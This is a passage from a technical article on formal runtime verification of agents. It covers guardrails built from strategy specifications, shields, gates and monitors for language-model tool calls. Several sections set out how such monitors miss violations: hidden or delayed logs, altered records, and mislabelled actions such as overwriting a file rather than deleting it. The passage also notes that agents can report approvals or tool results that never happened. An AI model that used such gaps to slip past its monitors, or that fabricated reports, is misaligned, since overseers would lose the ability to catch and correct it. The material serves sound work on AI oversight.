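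α₂ = Enforce₂(¬b ∧ G(d ↔ X b)).

The combined automaton now only has to record whether the previous round contained a delete. In the first round, and after any round without a delete, the two specifications permit ∅ and {d}. After a round with a delete, they permit only {b}. The round {d, b} can no longer occur, and the check succeeds.

The travel-expense process shows a less visible fault. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest eventual approval as a property to check. Suppose the traveller files every claim as customer-facing, explicitly assuming that the expense handler returns poorly documented claims for resubmission. The handler's own goal also permits denial, so the check finds a run in which the handler denies a poorly documented claim. No guardrail would flag this run, because the traveller and the handler both used allowed strategies.

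Aminof and colleagues give a second form of the check, which adds an agent that controls no atoms, so its only strategy is to do nothing. Its specification is to enforce φ, assuming all the other agents follow their own specifications. This agent's allowed set is non-empty exactly when φ is guaranteed, so a tool that tests specifications for emptiness can also run the check.

If any agent's allowed set is empty, no trace can arise and every φ passes trivially. The manager can detect this by first checking the formula "false", which passes only in that case. A pass can also mislead because φ is written wrongly, which is harder to notice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a benchmark on which language models translated natural language into a formal planning language. Only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right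 meaning.

### The three methods compared

| | Policy check | Check of the allowed sets | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | one agent's policy, a model of its environment, φ | a specification for every agent, φ | one agent's specification, the history so far |
| When it runs | before deployment, and after every change to the agent | before deployment, and after every change to a specification | after every round |
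| Success, or no alarm | φ holds on every branch of the model | φ holds however the agents choose within their sets | some allowed strategy still explains the history |
| Failure, or alarm | this agent can break φ in the model | some allowed combination breaks φ, though the actual agents may never use it | no allowed strategy explains the history, though φ may still hold |
| Cost | one query per reachable state, then model checking | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete to set up, then one pass over the history |

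The two methods in the right-hand columns have the same worst-case complexity because both depend on the automata for Cns. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, checking the allowed sets is only PSPACE-complete in φ, so the memory needed grows polynomially with the length of φ when the specifications stay fixed. A manager who has built the automata once can therefore test many global properties against them with modest extra memory.

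*COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report by a European research network, notes that the need for runtime verification "vanishes" once someone has answered the model-checking question before the run. This is true of a policy check with an accurate model. Runtime verification is still needed after a check of the allowed sets, because the result of that check depends on the agents following their specifications, and only observation can show whether they do.

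### How the offline check and the guardrails fit together

A guardrail does not take φ as an input, but a set of guardrails can still protect φ. If the check of the allowed sets succeeds and every agent, including the environment, has a guardrail for its own specification, then at least one guardrail has fired by the time a full history has irrevocably broken φ.

For the proof, take a full history h at which no guardrail has fired.

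1. Each guardrail is exact, so every agent v has an allowed strategy σᵥ that is consistent with h.
2. Together, these strategies produce exactly one trace. It begins with h, because at every turn in h the strategy σᵥ prescribes the move that agent v actually made.
3. The trace belongs to Cns(αᵥ) for every agent v. Since the offline check succeeded, the trace satisfies φ.
4. So h has a continuation that satisfies φ, and h has not irrevocably broken φ. ∎

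The earlier result on responsibility gaps is the special case in which φ is one agent's goal and the other agents' specifications are at least as strict as that agent's assumptions about them. The definition of enforcement then guarantees that the offline check succeeds, so the manager does not have to run it.

If φ is a safety property, the offline check's success is necessary as well as sufficient for the guardrails together to catch every breach of φ. When the check fails, its counterexample is a trace that violates φ but that every agent's allowed set explains. The trace has a bad prefix because φ is a safety property, yet no guardrail fires anywhere along it.

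The environment needs a guardrail whenever the offline check assumes that the environment follows its rules. An agent whose specification is Enforce(true) needs none, because its guardrail could never fire. The proof also assumes that the monitors read every atom correctly. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) reports that this can fail in practice when engineers verify a software component under an assumption and then monitor that assumption from inside the component's code, where some violations are not visible.

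Combining offline proof with runtime monitoring predates the work on agents. Hinrichs, Sistla and Zuck (2014), in *Model Check What You Can, Runtime Verify the Rest*, propose proving "if A, then B" offline and monitoring A during the run. In one example, they prove that a protocol never lets two processes into a critical section together as long as at most two compete for entry. The monitor then only has to count the competing processes. Mitsch and Platzer's method ModelPlex applies a similar idea to physical systems. It proves a model safe and generates monitors that check whether the real system complies with the model. For language-model agents, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, prove that chosen invariants hold on every trace a security policy permits, then enforce the policy at run time without a model of the agent.

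Hinrichs and colleagues add the condition that monitoring A should be easier than monitoring B directly, since otherwise the offline proof is pointless. Guardrails will often fail to meet this condition, because the automaton for a set of strategies can be much harder to build than a formula monitor for φ. The reason to use them must instead be that their alarms identify an agent and a move, and that some come while φ can still be satisfied.

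### Why an alarm does not mean that the property has failed

The converse of the theorem is false. The table uses φ = G ¬(d ∧ b) with the tightened specification for the service.

| History | Agent's guardrail | Service's guardrail | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {d}, {b} | no alarm | no alarm | intact |
| {d, b} | no alarm | alarm in round 1 | broken in round 1 |
| {d}, {d, b} | alarm in round 2 | no alarm | broken in round 2 |
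| {b} | no alarm | alarm in round 1 | intact |

In the last history, the service makes a backup that no delete required. This breaches its specification, but if nothing further happens, φ holds forever. The offline check covers only combinations of allowed strategies, so its result no longer applies to a run once an agent's behavior fits none of its allowed strategies. φ may still hold, either by luck or because the breach doesn't affect it.

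An alarm therefore signals to the manager that the offline guarantee no longer holds. Hinrichs and colleagues list several possible responses, such as issuing a warning, starting to monitor the global property itself, or switching to a property that matters after a fault. Starting a new monitor mid-run may require information about earlier rounds. A manager can avoid this problem by running a formula monitor for φ alongside the guardrails from the start.

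### Branches that the run did not reach

If no guardrail fires during a run, the theorem guarantees that the run satisfies φ, even if an agent's policy is outside its allowed set. But that policy may still prescribe forbidden moves at histories that have not occurred.

Suppose the agent's specification is again Enforce₁(G(d → X ¬d)), and its policy is to delete nothing until it sees a backup, then delete in every later round. The service has the original, looser specification, which allows extra backups but requires none until the agent deletes something. If the service makes no backup for a thousand rounds, the log stays empty and the guardrail does not fire, even though the policy was outside the allowed set from the start. The agent begins deleting after the first unprompted backup, and the agent's guardrail fires at the second delete. Under the tightened specification, the same backup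 would have triggered the service's guardrail before the agent deleted anything.

A policy check would find this fault before deployment if the model of the environment includes unprompted backups, but it would miss the fault too if the modeller left them out. Leucker (2011) cautions more generally in *Teaching Runtime Verification* that an offline verdict often refers to a model, and the real system may behave slightly differently.

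Repeated runs without an alarm add less evidence than one might expect, because each run reveals only one entry of the agent's strategy per round, and a deterministic agent reveals the same entries again if the service behaves the same way. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes monitors for software that runs agents in a loop, accordingly limits its guarantee to the record of a particular run and does not extend it to the worker that produced the record. If the agent samples its replies at random, even a history it has already met without incident remains uncertain, because the agent may choose a different move next time.

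## Violations the monitor cannot detect

A guardrail cannot detect forbidden moves that an agent would make on branches the run never reaches. It can also miss violations that occur during the run.

### Goals without a deadline

Suppose the agent has to free disk space at some point, so its specification is Enforce₁(F d), where d means that the agent deletes something. The agent controls d, so it can enforce F d alone. An agent that never deletes anything violates the specification, but its guardrail never fires. Even after a million rounds without a delete, the allowed strategy "make the first delete in round 1,000,001" still explains the history.

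Aminof and colleagues give the same example and note that their automata can handle violations that occur only on infinite traces. The automaton for Cns(α) rejects the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, …, so an engineer who has the agent's policy can find the fault before deployment.

The monitor can miss violations of the traveller's goal in the travel-expense process, which is F approval (the claim is eventually approved). One rule of De Giacomo and colleagues keeps a claim at its decision point until someone makes a valid choice. Suppose the traveller can guarantee approval by the customer-facing route and assumes that the executive manager denies every internal claim. The guardrail then triggers in the round when the traveller files a claim as internal. But if the traveller never chooses a travel type, the claim is never approved and the guardrail never triggers, because at every round the traveller could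 still choose the customer-facing route later.

### Which violations a finite history can reveal

A formula's form does not determine whether its guardrail can fire. The formulas G(d → F b) and G(b → F d) differ only in which event must follow the other. Amjad and colleagues use this request-and-acknowledge form as an example of a property that no finite history can confirm or refute. Even so, as shown earlier, the guardrail for Enforce₁(G(d → F b)) fires at the first delete. The guardrail for Enforce₁(G(b → F d)) never fires, because the agent can always make the delete later.

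A guardrail is unable to fire if and only if the agent can still enforce its property after every full history. This follows from the construction, which raises an alarm only if the property is unenforceable from the start or an unsafe move occurs. The manager can therefore check before deployment whether the alarm state is reachable. If it is unreachable, the guardrail misses every violation, and violations exist if and only if the automaton for Cns(α) rejects some trace.

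The usual definition of monitorability is too broad for a guardrail, which only reports violations. Bollig calls a property monitorable if every history has some continuation that leads to a definite verdict, whether "true" or "false". F d meets this definition because a single delete makes the verdict "true". Amjad and colleagues treat the two verdicts separately and call a property "bad monitorable" if it has at least one bad prefix or if every trace satisfies it. A monitor for a bad monitorable property may still miss some violations.

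| Agent's specification | Monitorable in Bollig's sense | Violations the guardrail detects |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce₁(G(d → X ¬d)) | yes | all |
| Enforce₁(F d ∧ G(d → X ¬d)) | yes | consecutive deletes, but not a failure ever to delete |
| Enforce₁(F d) | yes | none |
| Enforce₁(G F d) | no | none |
| Enforce₁((d ∧ G F d) ∨ G ¬d) | no | a first delete after round 1 |

In the last row, the agent must either start a regular clean-up in round 1 or leave the files alone for ever. If it deletes a file in round 1 and then stops, it violates the specification, but no later history can show this. Bauer and colleagues call a history like {d} an ugly prefix, because no continuation of it leads to a verdict.

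### What a deadline gains and costs

A deadline makes the missing delete detectable. "Delete within the first k rounds" is the formula

d ∨ X d ∨ … ∨ X^(k−1) d,

and k rounds without a delete form a bad prefix. The guardrail fires at the end of round k and points to the agent's inaction in that round, when a delete would still have met the deadline. The monitor needs only k + 2 states: one for each number of idle rounds from 0 to k − 1, one for "done" and one for the alarm.

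The new specification is stricter than the goal. An agent that makes its first delete in round k + 1 satisfies F d but sets off the alarm. The manager has to choose k. With a larger k, the monitor flags fewer slow agents but takes longer to detect idle ones.

A deadline can also make a goal unenforceable. Suppose the agent must eventually delete something, but only after a backup, and it may assume that the service enforces F b (a backup eventually happens). Without a deadline, the agent can wait for the backup and then delete. If the agent must delete within k rounds, for any fixed k, the service may make its first backup in round k + 1, so no strategy meets the deadline and the allowed set is empty. The manager can avoid this by counting the k rounds from the backup.

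These deadlines are counted in rounds. Deadlines in clock time require a timed logic, and Bollig shows that combining time with reasoning about an observer's knowledge quickly makes the problems undecidable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that temporal logic over past events can express "an alarm fires within k steps" but not a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window, because the logic cannot aggregate numbers.

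Bauer and colleagues proposed another remedy, a logic called RV-LTL. When no definite verdict is possible, it gives a presumptive one by treating the history as if the run had ended there. For F d, the verdict is "presumably false" until the first delete. Amjad and colleagues object that such verdicts can be arbitrary. Their example is a light that alternates between on and off, monitored for the property that it is on infinitely often. The presumptive verdict depends only on whether the light was on at the last observation.

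If the agent declares its task finished by setting an atom "end", the manager can forbid "end" before the first delete. The guardrail then catches an agent that stops before deleting anything, but it still does not catch one that runs forever without deleting anything.

### Hidden moves

The monitor described so far sees every atom. Bollig defines knowledge for an observer who sees only some of them. The observer knows a fact if it is true in every execution that fits the observations so far. In a guardrail, the observer therefore knows of a violation when every history that fits the observations leads to an alarm state.

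Bollig's knowledge monitor tracks this with a set of possible states, called a belief set. Applied to the guardrail automaton, it works as follows:

1. Start with the set that contains only the initial state.
2. After each round, take every state in the set and every outcome of the round that agrees with the visible atoms. The new set contains all the states to which these combinations lead.
3. Raise the alarm if every state in the new set is an alarm state.

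An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, so 20 states give more than a million sets. This exponential growth comes on top of the doubly exponential growth in constructing the automaton. The monitor can compute each next set during the run instead of storing a table of all of them. It then needs only n bits of memory, but each round takes longer than a table lookup.

The monitor fires only when every state in its belief set is an alarm state, which prevents false alarms but lets some violations go undetected. Suppose the specification is Enforce₁(G(d → X ¬d)), which forbids consecutive deletes, and the monitor cannot observe d. From round 2 onwards, the belief set contains the alarm state but also states in which the agent has done nothing wrong, so the monitor never fires. If it instead fired whenever at least one state was an alarm state, it would miss no violations, but it would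 fire on every agent in round 2.

### Deletes that appear in the log one round late

Suppose each delete appears in the log one round after it happens, and the monitor reads only the log. The specification again forbids consecutive deletes. The model needs four states. "Clear" and "deleted" record whether the last round contained a delete, and two alarm states record the same thing after a violation. The agent deletes in rounds 1 and 2 and does nothing in round 3.

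| Round | Agent's move | New log entry | States that fit the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delete | none | clear, deleted | no alarm |
| 2 | delete | delete from round 1 | clear, alarm with a delete in the last round | no alarm |
| 3 | nothing | delete from round 2 | both alarm states | alarm |

In round 2, the log shows that the state after round 1 was not "clear", but the monitor cannot yet determine whether the agent has just deleted again. The next entry resolves this, so the monitor raises the alarm in round 3 for a violation that happened in round 2.

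The argument for blaming the last move now fails, because it required that a different move in the last round would have kept the history within the specification, and no move in round 3 could have prevented this alarm. In this case, the monitor can still identify the move that caused the violation if it stores the round in which each possible history first violated the specification, because every history that fits the log begins with {d}, {d}. But if the agent is never allowed to delete files and the monitor checks the disk only every third round, a missing file proves that a violation occurred but not in which of the three rounds.

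A monitor that ignores the delay can report a violation by a party that committed none. Suppose the service's specification is Enforce₂(G(d → X b)) and the actual history is {d}, {b}, ∅, so the backup comes on time. If the delete is recorded a round late, the recorded history is ∅, {d, b}, ∅, in which the delete in round 2 has no backup in round 3. The service's guardrail then fires, although the service did what the manager required.

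### Checking in advance whether a violation will come to light

Bollig calls a fault diagnosable with delay D if the observer always knows about it within D steps of its occurrence. If the fault is the round in which the agent first violates its specification, the late log gives D = 1. Diagnosability fails exactly when two executions look the same to the observer up to D steps after a fault in one of them, while the other is still free of faults. The manager can search for such a pair before deployment, in time polynomial in the size of the system model if D is written in unary.

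Even if the observer eventually detects every violation, there may be no fixed limit D on the number of rounds this takes. If the log eventually delivers every entry but with no limit on the delay, the observer always detects the violation, but for every D there is a run in which detection takes more than D rounds.

Detection also depends on whether the observer can count rounds. Bollig mostly assumes synchronous observation, in which every round produces an observation, even if it is empty. Many logs record only events, so {d}, {d} looks the same as {d}, ∅, {d}. With such a log, the monitor can never be certain that two deletes were consecutive unless the entries carry round numbers or usable timestamps.

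### Lost and altered records

Hidden atoms leave gaps in the record, but what remains is correct. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies channels that change the record itself. Its examples include messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order and drones whose lost telemetry causes spurious readings. The paper uses a logic to describe four kinds of change and examines which properties are immune to each. The table shows how the same four changes affect two guardrails that assume the record is correct.

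| Change to the record | Guardrail for "never delete" | Guardrail for "no consecutive deletes" |
|---|---|---|
| A round is missing | missed violations | missed violations and false alarms |
| Two neighbouring rounds swap places | same verdict once both have arrived | missed violations and false alarms |
| A round appears twice | same verdict | false alarms |
| One round replaces another | missed violations and false alarms | missed violations and false alarms |

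For instance, losing the empty round in {d}, ∅, {d} leaves {d}, {d}, which sets off the second guardrail without cause. The first guardrail is more robust because it depends only on whether a delete occurs, not on its position. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) reports that Joshi and colleagues have an algorithm that determines in advance whether a monitor can soundly check a given LTL formula when the trace temporarily loses events.

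### Wrong labels

A language-model agent produces text and tool calls, not atoms, so someone has to write a labelling function that determines which atoms are true in each round. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines it as a function from the sequence of inputs and outputs so far to the set of true atoms. In the simplest case it needs only the latest exchange, but it often needs the earlier history too, because a single output may reveal only part of what matters.

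The guardrail is guaranteed to fire exactly when no allowed strategy explains the labelled history, whether or not the labels are correct.

Suppose the agent is forbidden to delete anything, and the labelling function recognises only the standard delete command. If the agent overwrites a file with an empty one, the function returns ∅ instead of {d}, and the guardrail misses the violation. If the agent quotes the command in an explanation to a user and the function returns {d}, the guardrail reports a violation although the agent deleted nothing. The proof that the last move caused the violation does not prevent this false alarm, because the atom d in that round does not represent a move by the agent.

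The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the run because the alarm is permanent. If the labeling function wrongly reports a delete with probability 0.001 in each round, independently of other rounds, a harmless run of 1,000 rounds ends in an alarm with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

The function's errors have the opposite effects when the specification requires an action. If the agent deletes a file just before the deadline and the function misses the deletion, the guardrail flags an agent that complied. If the function reports a deletion that never happened, an agent that did nothing appears to have met the deadline.

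When guardrails rely on assumptions about other agents, a missed label for one agent can disable another agent's guardrail. In the example of the service that needs a pause after each backup, suppose the history is ∅, {d}, {b} but the labelling function misses the backup. The agent's guardrail then receives ∅, {d}, ∅, in which the service appears to have broken the assumption, so the guardrail can no longer fire. The service's own guardrail also fires without cause.

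Some atoms have no reliable source. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from three existing collections through a temporal-logic monitor. The recordings rarely contain approvals and never contain timestamps, so rules that depend on the history can only detect risky types of action. For the rule "delete only after approval", a monitor that treats a missing approval as false flags every delete, while one that treats it as unknown can never confirm a violation.

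The agent's messages are a poor substitute for missing records, because the agent can report an approval or a check that never took place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that compares the numbers in an agent's answer with the results of its tool calls. If the agent has called no tool, the monitor has nothing to compare the answer with and cannot detect a fabricated result. Labels taken from the tools' records avoid this weakness, but only for actions that pass through those tools.

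## From raising an alarm to blocking a move

De Giacomo and colleagues use guardrails only to raise a red flag. By the time a guardrail attributes a delete to the agent, the file is already gone. But if the agent has to submit every move before it takes effect, the organisation can use the same automaton to let safe moves through and block the others.

### Checking a move before it takes effect

When the agent proposes a move, the gate has the automaton's current state and any moves that other agents have already made in the round. It can check the proposed move before the round is complete because, in the corrected automaton, an unsafe move leads to the rejecting state however the others complete the round, and a safe move never does. The gate can therefore fill in anything for the missing moves, such as "nothing happens", and look up the resulting round in the transition table. If the entry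 is the rejecting state, the gate refuses the move or replaces it with a safe one.

This works only because the corrected automaton tests moves instead of states. Under G(d → b), a gate that tested the resulting state could not allow or block a delete until the service replied.

Suppose the specification is α₁ = Enforce₁(G(d → X b)), without an assumption, and the agent proposes a delete in round 2.

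| Round | Proposed move | Table entry | Move that takes effect | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | clear | nothing | clear |
| 2 | delete | alarm | nothing | clear |
| 3 | nothing | clear | nothing | clear |

The gate stops the delete in the same round in which the guardrail would have raised its alarm, but the file still exists.

If the agent can enforce its property at the start, the gate always has a safe move to offer. To see this, take any state from which the agent can enforce the property. Some strategy does so, and it prescribes a move for the agent's turn. After that move, the strategy still guarantees the property however the others complete the round, so the move is safe. The round then ends in a state from which the agent can again enforce its property, and the argument repeats. ∎

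Refusing a move is enough only when idling is safe. The backup service's specification is Enforce₂(G(d → X b)), so idling in the round after a delete would break the formula, and a gate would have to order a backup in that round.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of gates for tool-using agents, avoids this complication by applying policies only to actions with an external effect, so blocking an action can never violate a policy. Ray proves that a gate which never alters a compliant run can enforce exactly the safety properties whose bad prefixes an algorithm can recognise. This result assumes that every relevant action passes through the gate. In the running example, the event that breaks G(d → X b) is a missing backup, which no gate on the agent can prevent. The gate has to stop the delete one round earlier, so it also stops deletes that the service would have backed up.

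### Shields

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed a similar component for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. Their shield reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output immediately. The design and the shield together must satisfy the chosen properties, whatever the design does. The shield must also interfere as little as possible, because the design may have useful behaviour that the properties do not cover.

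Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after both have had red. A shield that always showed red to both roads would satisfy all three properties, but it would be useless.

The third property makes minimal interference difficult. Suppose the farm road has green and the design's next output is green for both roads. The shield can correct this to green for the farm road alone or to red for both. If it keeps the farm road green and the design then gives green to the highway, the shield must deviate again by showing red to both roads before it can follow the design. But the design's second output would be legitimate if the intended first output was red for both. Bloem and colleagues therefore have the shield track every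 output that may have been intended, and count a second violation only when the new output is consistent with none of them. They require the shield to follow the design again within k steps. If a second violation occurs during this recovery, the shield still enforces the properties but no longer limits its deviations.

They build a shield by solving a safety game like the one behind the guardrail. The system moves last in each step of their game, so testing the resulting state is enough.

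*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews shields for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends shields to specifications with numbers. In one example, the environment chooses a whole number x in each step and the agent answers with a number y. If x is below 10, y must be above 9 in the next step. If x is at least 10, y must not exceed x in the same step. The environment plays 15, 15, 7, 5, 10, and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The shield lets the first four answers pass. In the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because x is now 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only permitted value.

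### Safety controllers with a backup

A shield requires the solution of a game, which can be expensive. Abate and colleagues avoid the game with a design that they call a safety controller. It has three parts:

- The performance controller does the actual work but may be faulty. It can even be a human operator.
- The backup controller is less capable, but it can keep the system safe for ever from a known set of states, the high-assurance region.
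- The assurance mechanism chooses between the two controllers at every step, using a formula monitor and a simulation of the system.

The performance controller may leave the high-assurance region if it submits a plan that leads back. At each step, it submits its planned inputs for a limited number of steps, and the assurance mechanism simulates them. If they return the system to the region without producing a bad prefix, the mechanism applies the first input and stores the rest. Otherwise, it applies the remaining inputs from the last approved plan, which return the system to the region, and then gives the backup controller permanent control. Abate and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe for all time.

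For example, suppose the agent has to check the archive in the round after every delete, so the property is G(d → X c), and the agent controls both d and c. The backup controller never does anything, which is safe whenever no check is due. To delete a file in round 2, the agent submits the plan "delete, then check", and the mechanism approves it because no check is due when the plan ends. If the agent then tries to skip the check in round 3, the mechanism carries out the stored check and the agent loses control for the rest of the run. A gate built from the game would have replaced only that move.

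### Why safe moves do not secure liveness

None of these designs ensures that an agent reaches its goal. Under Enforce₁(F d), postponing the delete is always safe, so the gate never intervenes, even if the agent postpones it forever. Abate and colleagues leave out liveness because they consider guaranteeing it essentially equivalent to the synthesis problem they want to avoid.

Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate cannot take back a payment, and blocking payments also disturbs runs in which the confirmation would have come. A component that is allowed to hold a payment until the confirmation arrives could enforce the rule. A gate built from a guardrail blocks every payment if another agent controls the confirmation. If the paying agent controls it, the gate blocks no payments, and the agent can put off the confirmation forever.

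A deadline would solve the problem, but with the drawbacks described earlier. The gate would let the agent idle until the last permitted round and then force the delete. The manager could also replace the agent with one fixed strategy that reaches the goal, but this would leave the agent no choices.

### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce liveness while leaving the agent most of its freedom. Their Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs) work on a finite model of the environment and a policy that assigns a probability to each available action. A strategy template restricts the policy in three ways:

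- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a co-live action only finitely many times.
- A live group is a set of actions. If the agent keeps returning to states where these actions are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

Every policy that follows a winning template achieves the objective, so one short template represents infinitely many strategies. The template also lets the shield enforce a requirement on the infinite run by counting. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and lowers the probability of a co-live action each time the agent takes it. For a live group, it counts the visits since the agent last took one of the group's actions, multiplies the count by an enforcement parameter γ, and adds the result to the probability of each action in the group. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, removes actions at or below a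 small threshold, and rescales again.

In the running example, let the goal be G F d (delete again and again), and let the agent's policy almost never delete anything by itself. The delete forms a live group. After n rounds without a delete, its probability is about

γn / (1 + γn).

With γ = 0.1, the probability of the delete reaches one half after ten idle rounds. If the threshold is 0.05, the shield blocks idling after 190 idle rounds, which makes the delete certain. With γ = 0.5 and the same threshold, this happens after 38 idle rounds. The manager can change γ during the run, for instance raising it in an emergency, and can add new goals without retraining the agent.

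Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy achieves the objective from every state where this is possible, either in every run or with probability 1, depending on the template. They also prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the parameters can be set so that shielding lowers the probability of each history that can still lead to success by at most an arbitrarily small amount. But a γ that barely changes the agent's behavior in the first thousand rounds also does little to make the delete happen in those rounds.

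### How STARs performed

Anand and colleagues tested STARs in three simulated environments. In FactoryBot, a robot on a grid follows a policy that maximises its average reward, and the shield adds the goal of repeatedly visiting a certain region. They ran the test for 100,000 steps on each of 383 random grids. Raising γ increased visits and reduced reward, and both effects were stronger when the region lay far from the rewards. They also tried perturbing the policy at random, which never raised visits above a very low level and produced far fewer than STARs at a similar reward. They did not compare STARs with the closest earlier liveness shield, because its software is not public.

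The scaling test used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook together. Computing the shield for a model with 2.2 million states took about an hour, but this only has to be done once, before deployment.

In LunarLander, a spacecraft had learned to land safely, but not on any particular spot. The experimenters then placed a landing pad at a random position and ran 200 simulations with each type of shield. The safety shield prevented the craft from leaving the area or landing beside the pad.

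| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield tripled the share of landings on the pad but made them slower, since it only blocked wrong moves, whereas STARs steered the craft towards the pad. Reaching 87 percent required a well-chosen γ, and the theorems do not cover this experiment. The shield used a 60 × 60 grid on which each action moves the craft by one cell, but the real dynamics have eight dimensions.

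### What changes when the monitor intervenes

When the gate blocks a delete, the delete never becomes part of the history, so no violation occurs and the guardrail raises no alarm. The manager can instead log an attempted breach, with the automaton's state, the proposed move and its replacement. The argument about the last move still applies, because the proposal would have caused a minimal violation if the gate had let it through. The log is also more informative than the alarm, which stays on after the first violation. The gate keeps the run in states from which the agent can enforce its property, so it registers each further attempt separately.

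The gate selects the replacement move, so the agent is not responsible for the result. If a deadline forces a deletion, the automaton determines only that some file must be deleted, so someone has to decide in advance which one.

Blocking also affects what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate. When a gate blocks an action in the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Recordings of runs without a gate therefore cannot show how well a gate will work. Some gates are designed to make use of the agent's reaction. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a language model can use the feedback on a refused tool call to correct the call.

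An over-strict specification does more harm in a gate than in a monitor, because the gate stops the agent from completing its task, while the monitor only raises a false alarm that someone has to spend time examining. Under Enforce₁(G(d → X b)), an agent that has to free disk space can never do it, even if the service makes every backup on time. In Ray's tests with a language-model agent, the stricter of two gates reduced task success from 25.4 to 18.0 percent.

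A wrong label can do less damage with a gate than with a monitor. If the labelling function mistakes one harmless action for a delete, a monitor stays in alarm for the rest of the run, whereas a gate blocks that one action and the agent can carry on.

Missing information is harder to handle for a gate than for a monitor, because a monitor can withhold its alarm when the evidence is unclear, while a gate must always allow some action, even if that action is idling. Suppose the agent must delete a file in exactly the rounds that follow a backup, and the gate cannot observe backups. From round 2 onwards, neither deleting nor idling is certain to be safe.

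Assumptions weaken a gate too, because once the service breaks the assumption made about it, the gate lets every later delete through. To prevent this, the manager can switch to a gate without assumptions as soon as the service's own guardrail fires.

### Specifications that no shield can enforce

If the agent cannot enforce its property at the start, a gate would have to refuse every move, including doing nothing. A more sophisticated shield would not help, because the agent and a working shield would together form a strategy that enforces the property, and no such strategy exists.

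Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, report that this problem is common and offer a way to find its cause. In their example, the environment again chooses a whole number x and the system answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is at least 2, y must be below x. The system can follow either rule alone, but if the environment plays 1 and then 2, the second y must be above 1 and below 2, and no whole number is.

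To find such sequences, they write out the specification for one step, then two, and so on, and have a solver search for environment moves that lead to a violation whatever the system does. If no fixed sequence works, they search for environment moves that depend on what the system does. For the specification d ∧ G(d → X b), which requires a delete in round 1 and a backup in the round after every delete, the whole explanation is that the service might not make a backup in round 2.

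The manager can then weaken the goal, add an assumption, or fall back on best-effort strategies. A gate for a best-effort set allows a move if at least one best-effort strategy still explains the history after that move is added. Because the set is never empty, such a move always exists. For the disk-space goal F d ∧ G(d → X b), this gate would allow the first delete and block a second delete while the goal is still attainable, but it could not guarantee that the goal is met.

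## Results with language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on files, accounts and databases through tool calls, structured requests that the model writes and a program carries out. A monitor or gate can therefore sit between the model and its tools. Researchers have tested several such systems, which compare the agent's behaviour with rules, temporal formulas or a statistical model. None of the systems in this section compares it with a set of allowed strategies or solves a game to find the safe moves. The results are therefore evidence about guardrails only where a guardrail and a formula monitor would behave alike.

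The agents ran on models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Differences between methods on the same model are therefore more informative than absolute scores.

### What the systems check

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a language for rules with a trigger, conditions on the current situation and a response, such as blocking the action. Its rules mostly concern one action at a time.

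Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose policies relate calls to one another. One policy lets the agent look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. When the model writes a call, Agent-C translates the policy and the run so far into first-order logic. A solver then checks whether the run, with the new call added, has any finite continuation that complies. If not, Agent-C rejects the call and makes the model write another.

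In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write contracts in LTLf. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must meet while the assumption holds. Their system, ContrAgent, blocks any call that would make the guarantee permanently false while the assumption can still come true. It can also score finished runs from a log.

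After every step, TRAC, the monitor in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, rewrites its LTL formula into one that the rest of the run must satisfy. For example, "eventually pick the parcel up and later put it down" becomes "eventually put it down" once the agent picks the parcel up. TRAC reports a violation when the remaining formula is "false". This technique, called progression, can report a violation later than the first bad prefix. ContrAgent also uses it.

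Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an existing monitor whose rules can refer to particular payees or files and to what happened to them earlier in the run.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk instead. It uses recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. During a run, it computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ.

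### When the alarm can come

Many policies in these tests allow an action only if something else has already happened, such as "issue a refund only after an approval". For these rules, as for "never delete", a guardrail and a formula monitor fire at the same call, because the agent can follow the rule on its own.

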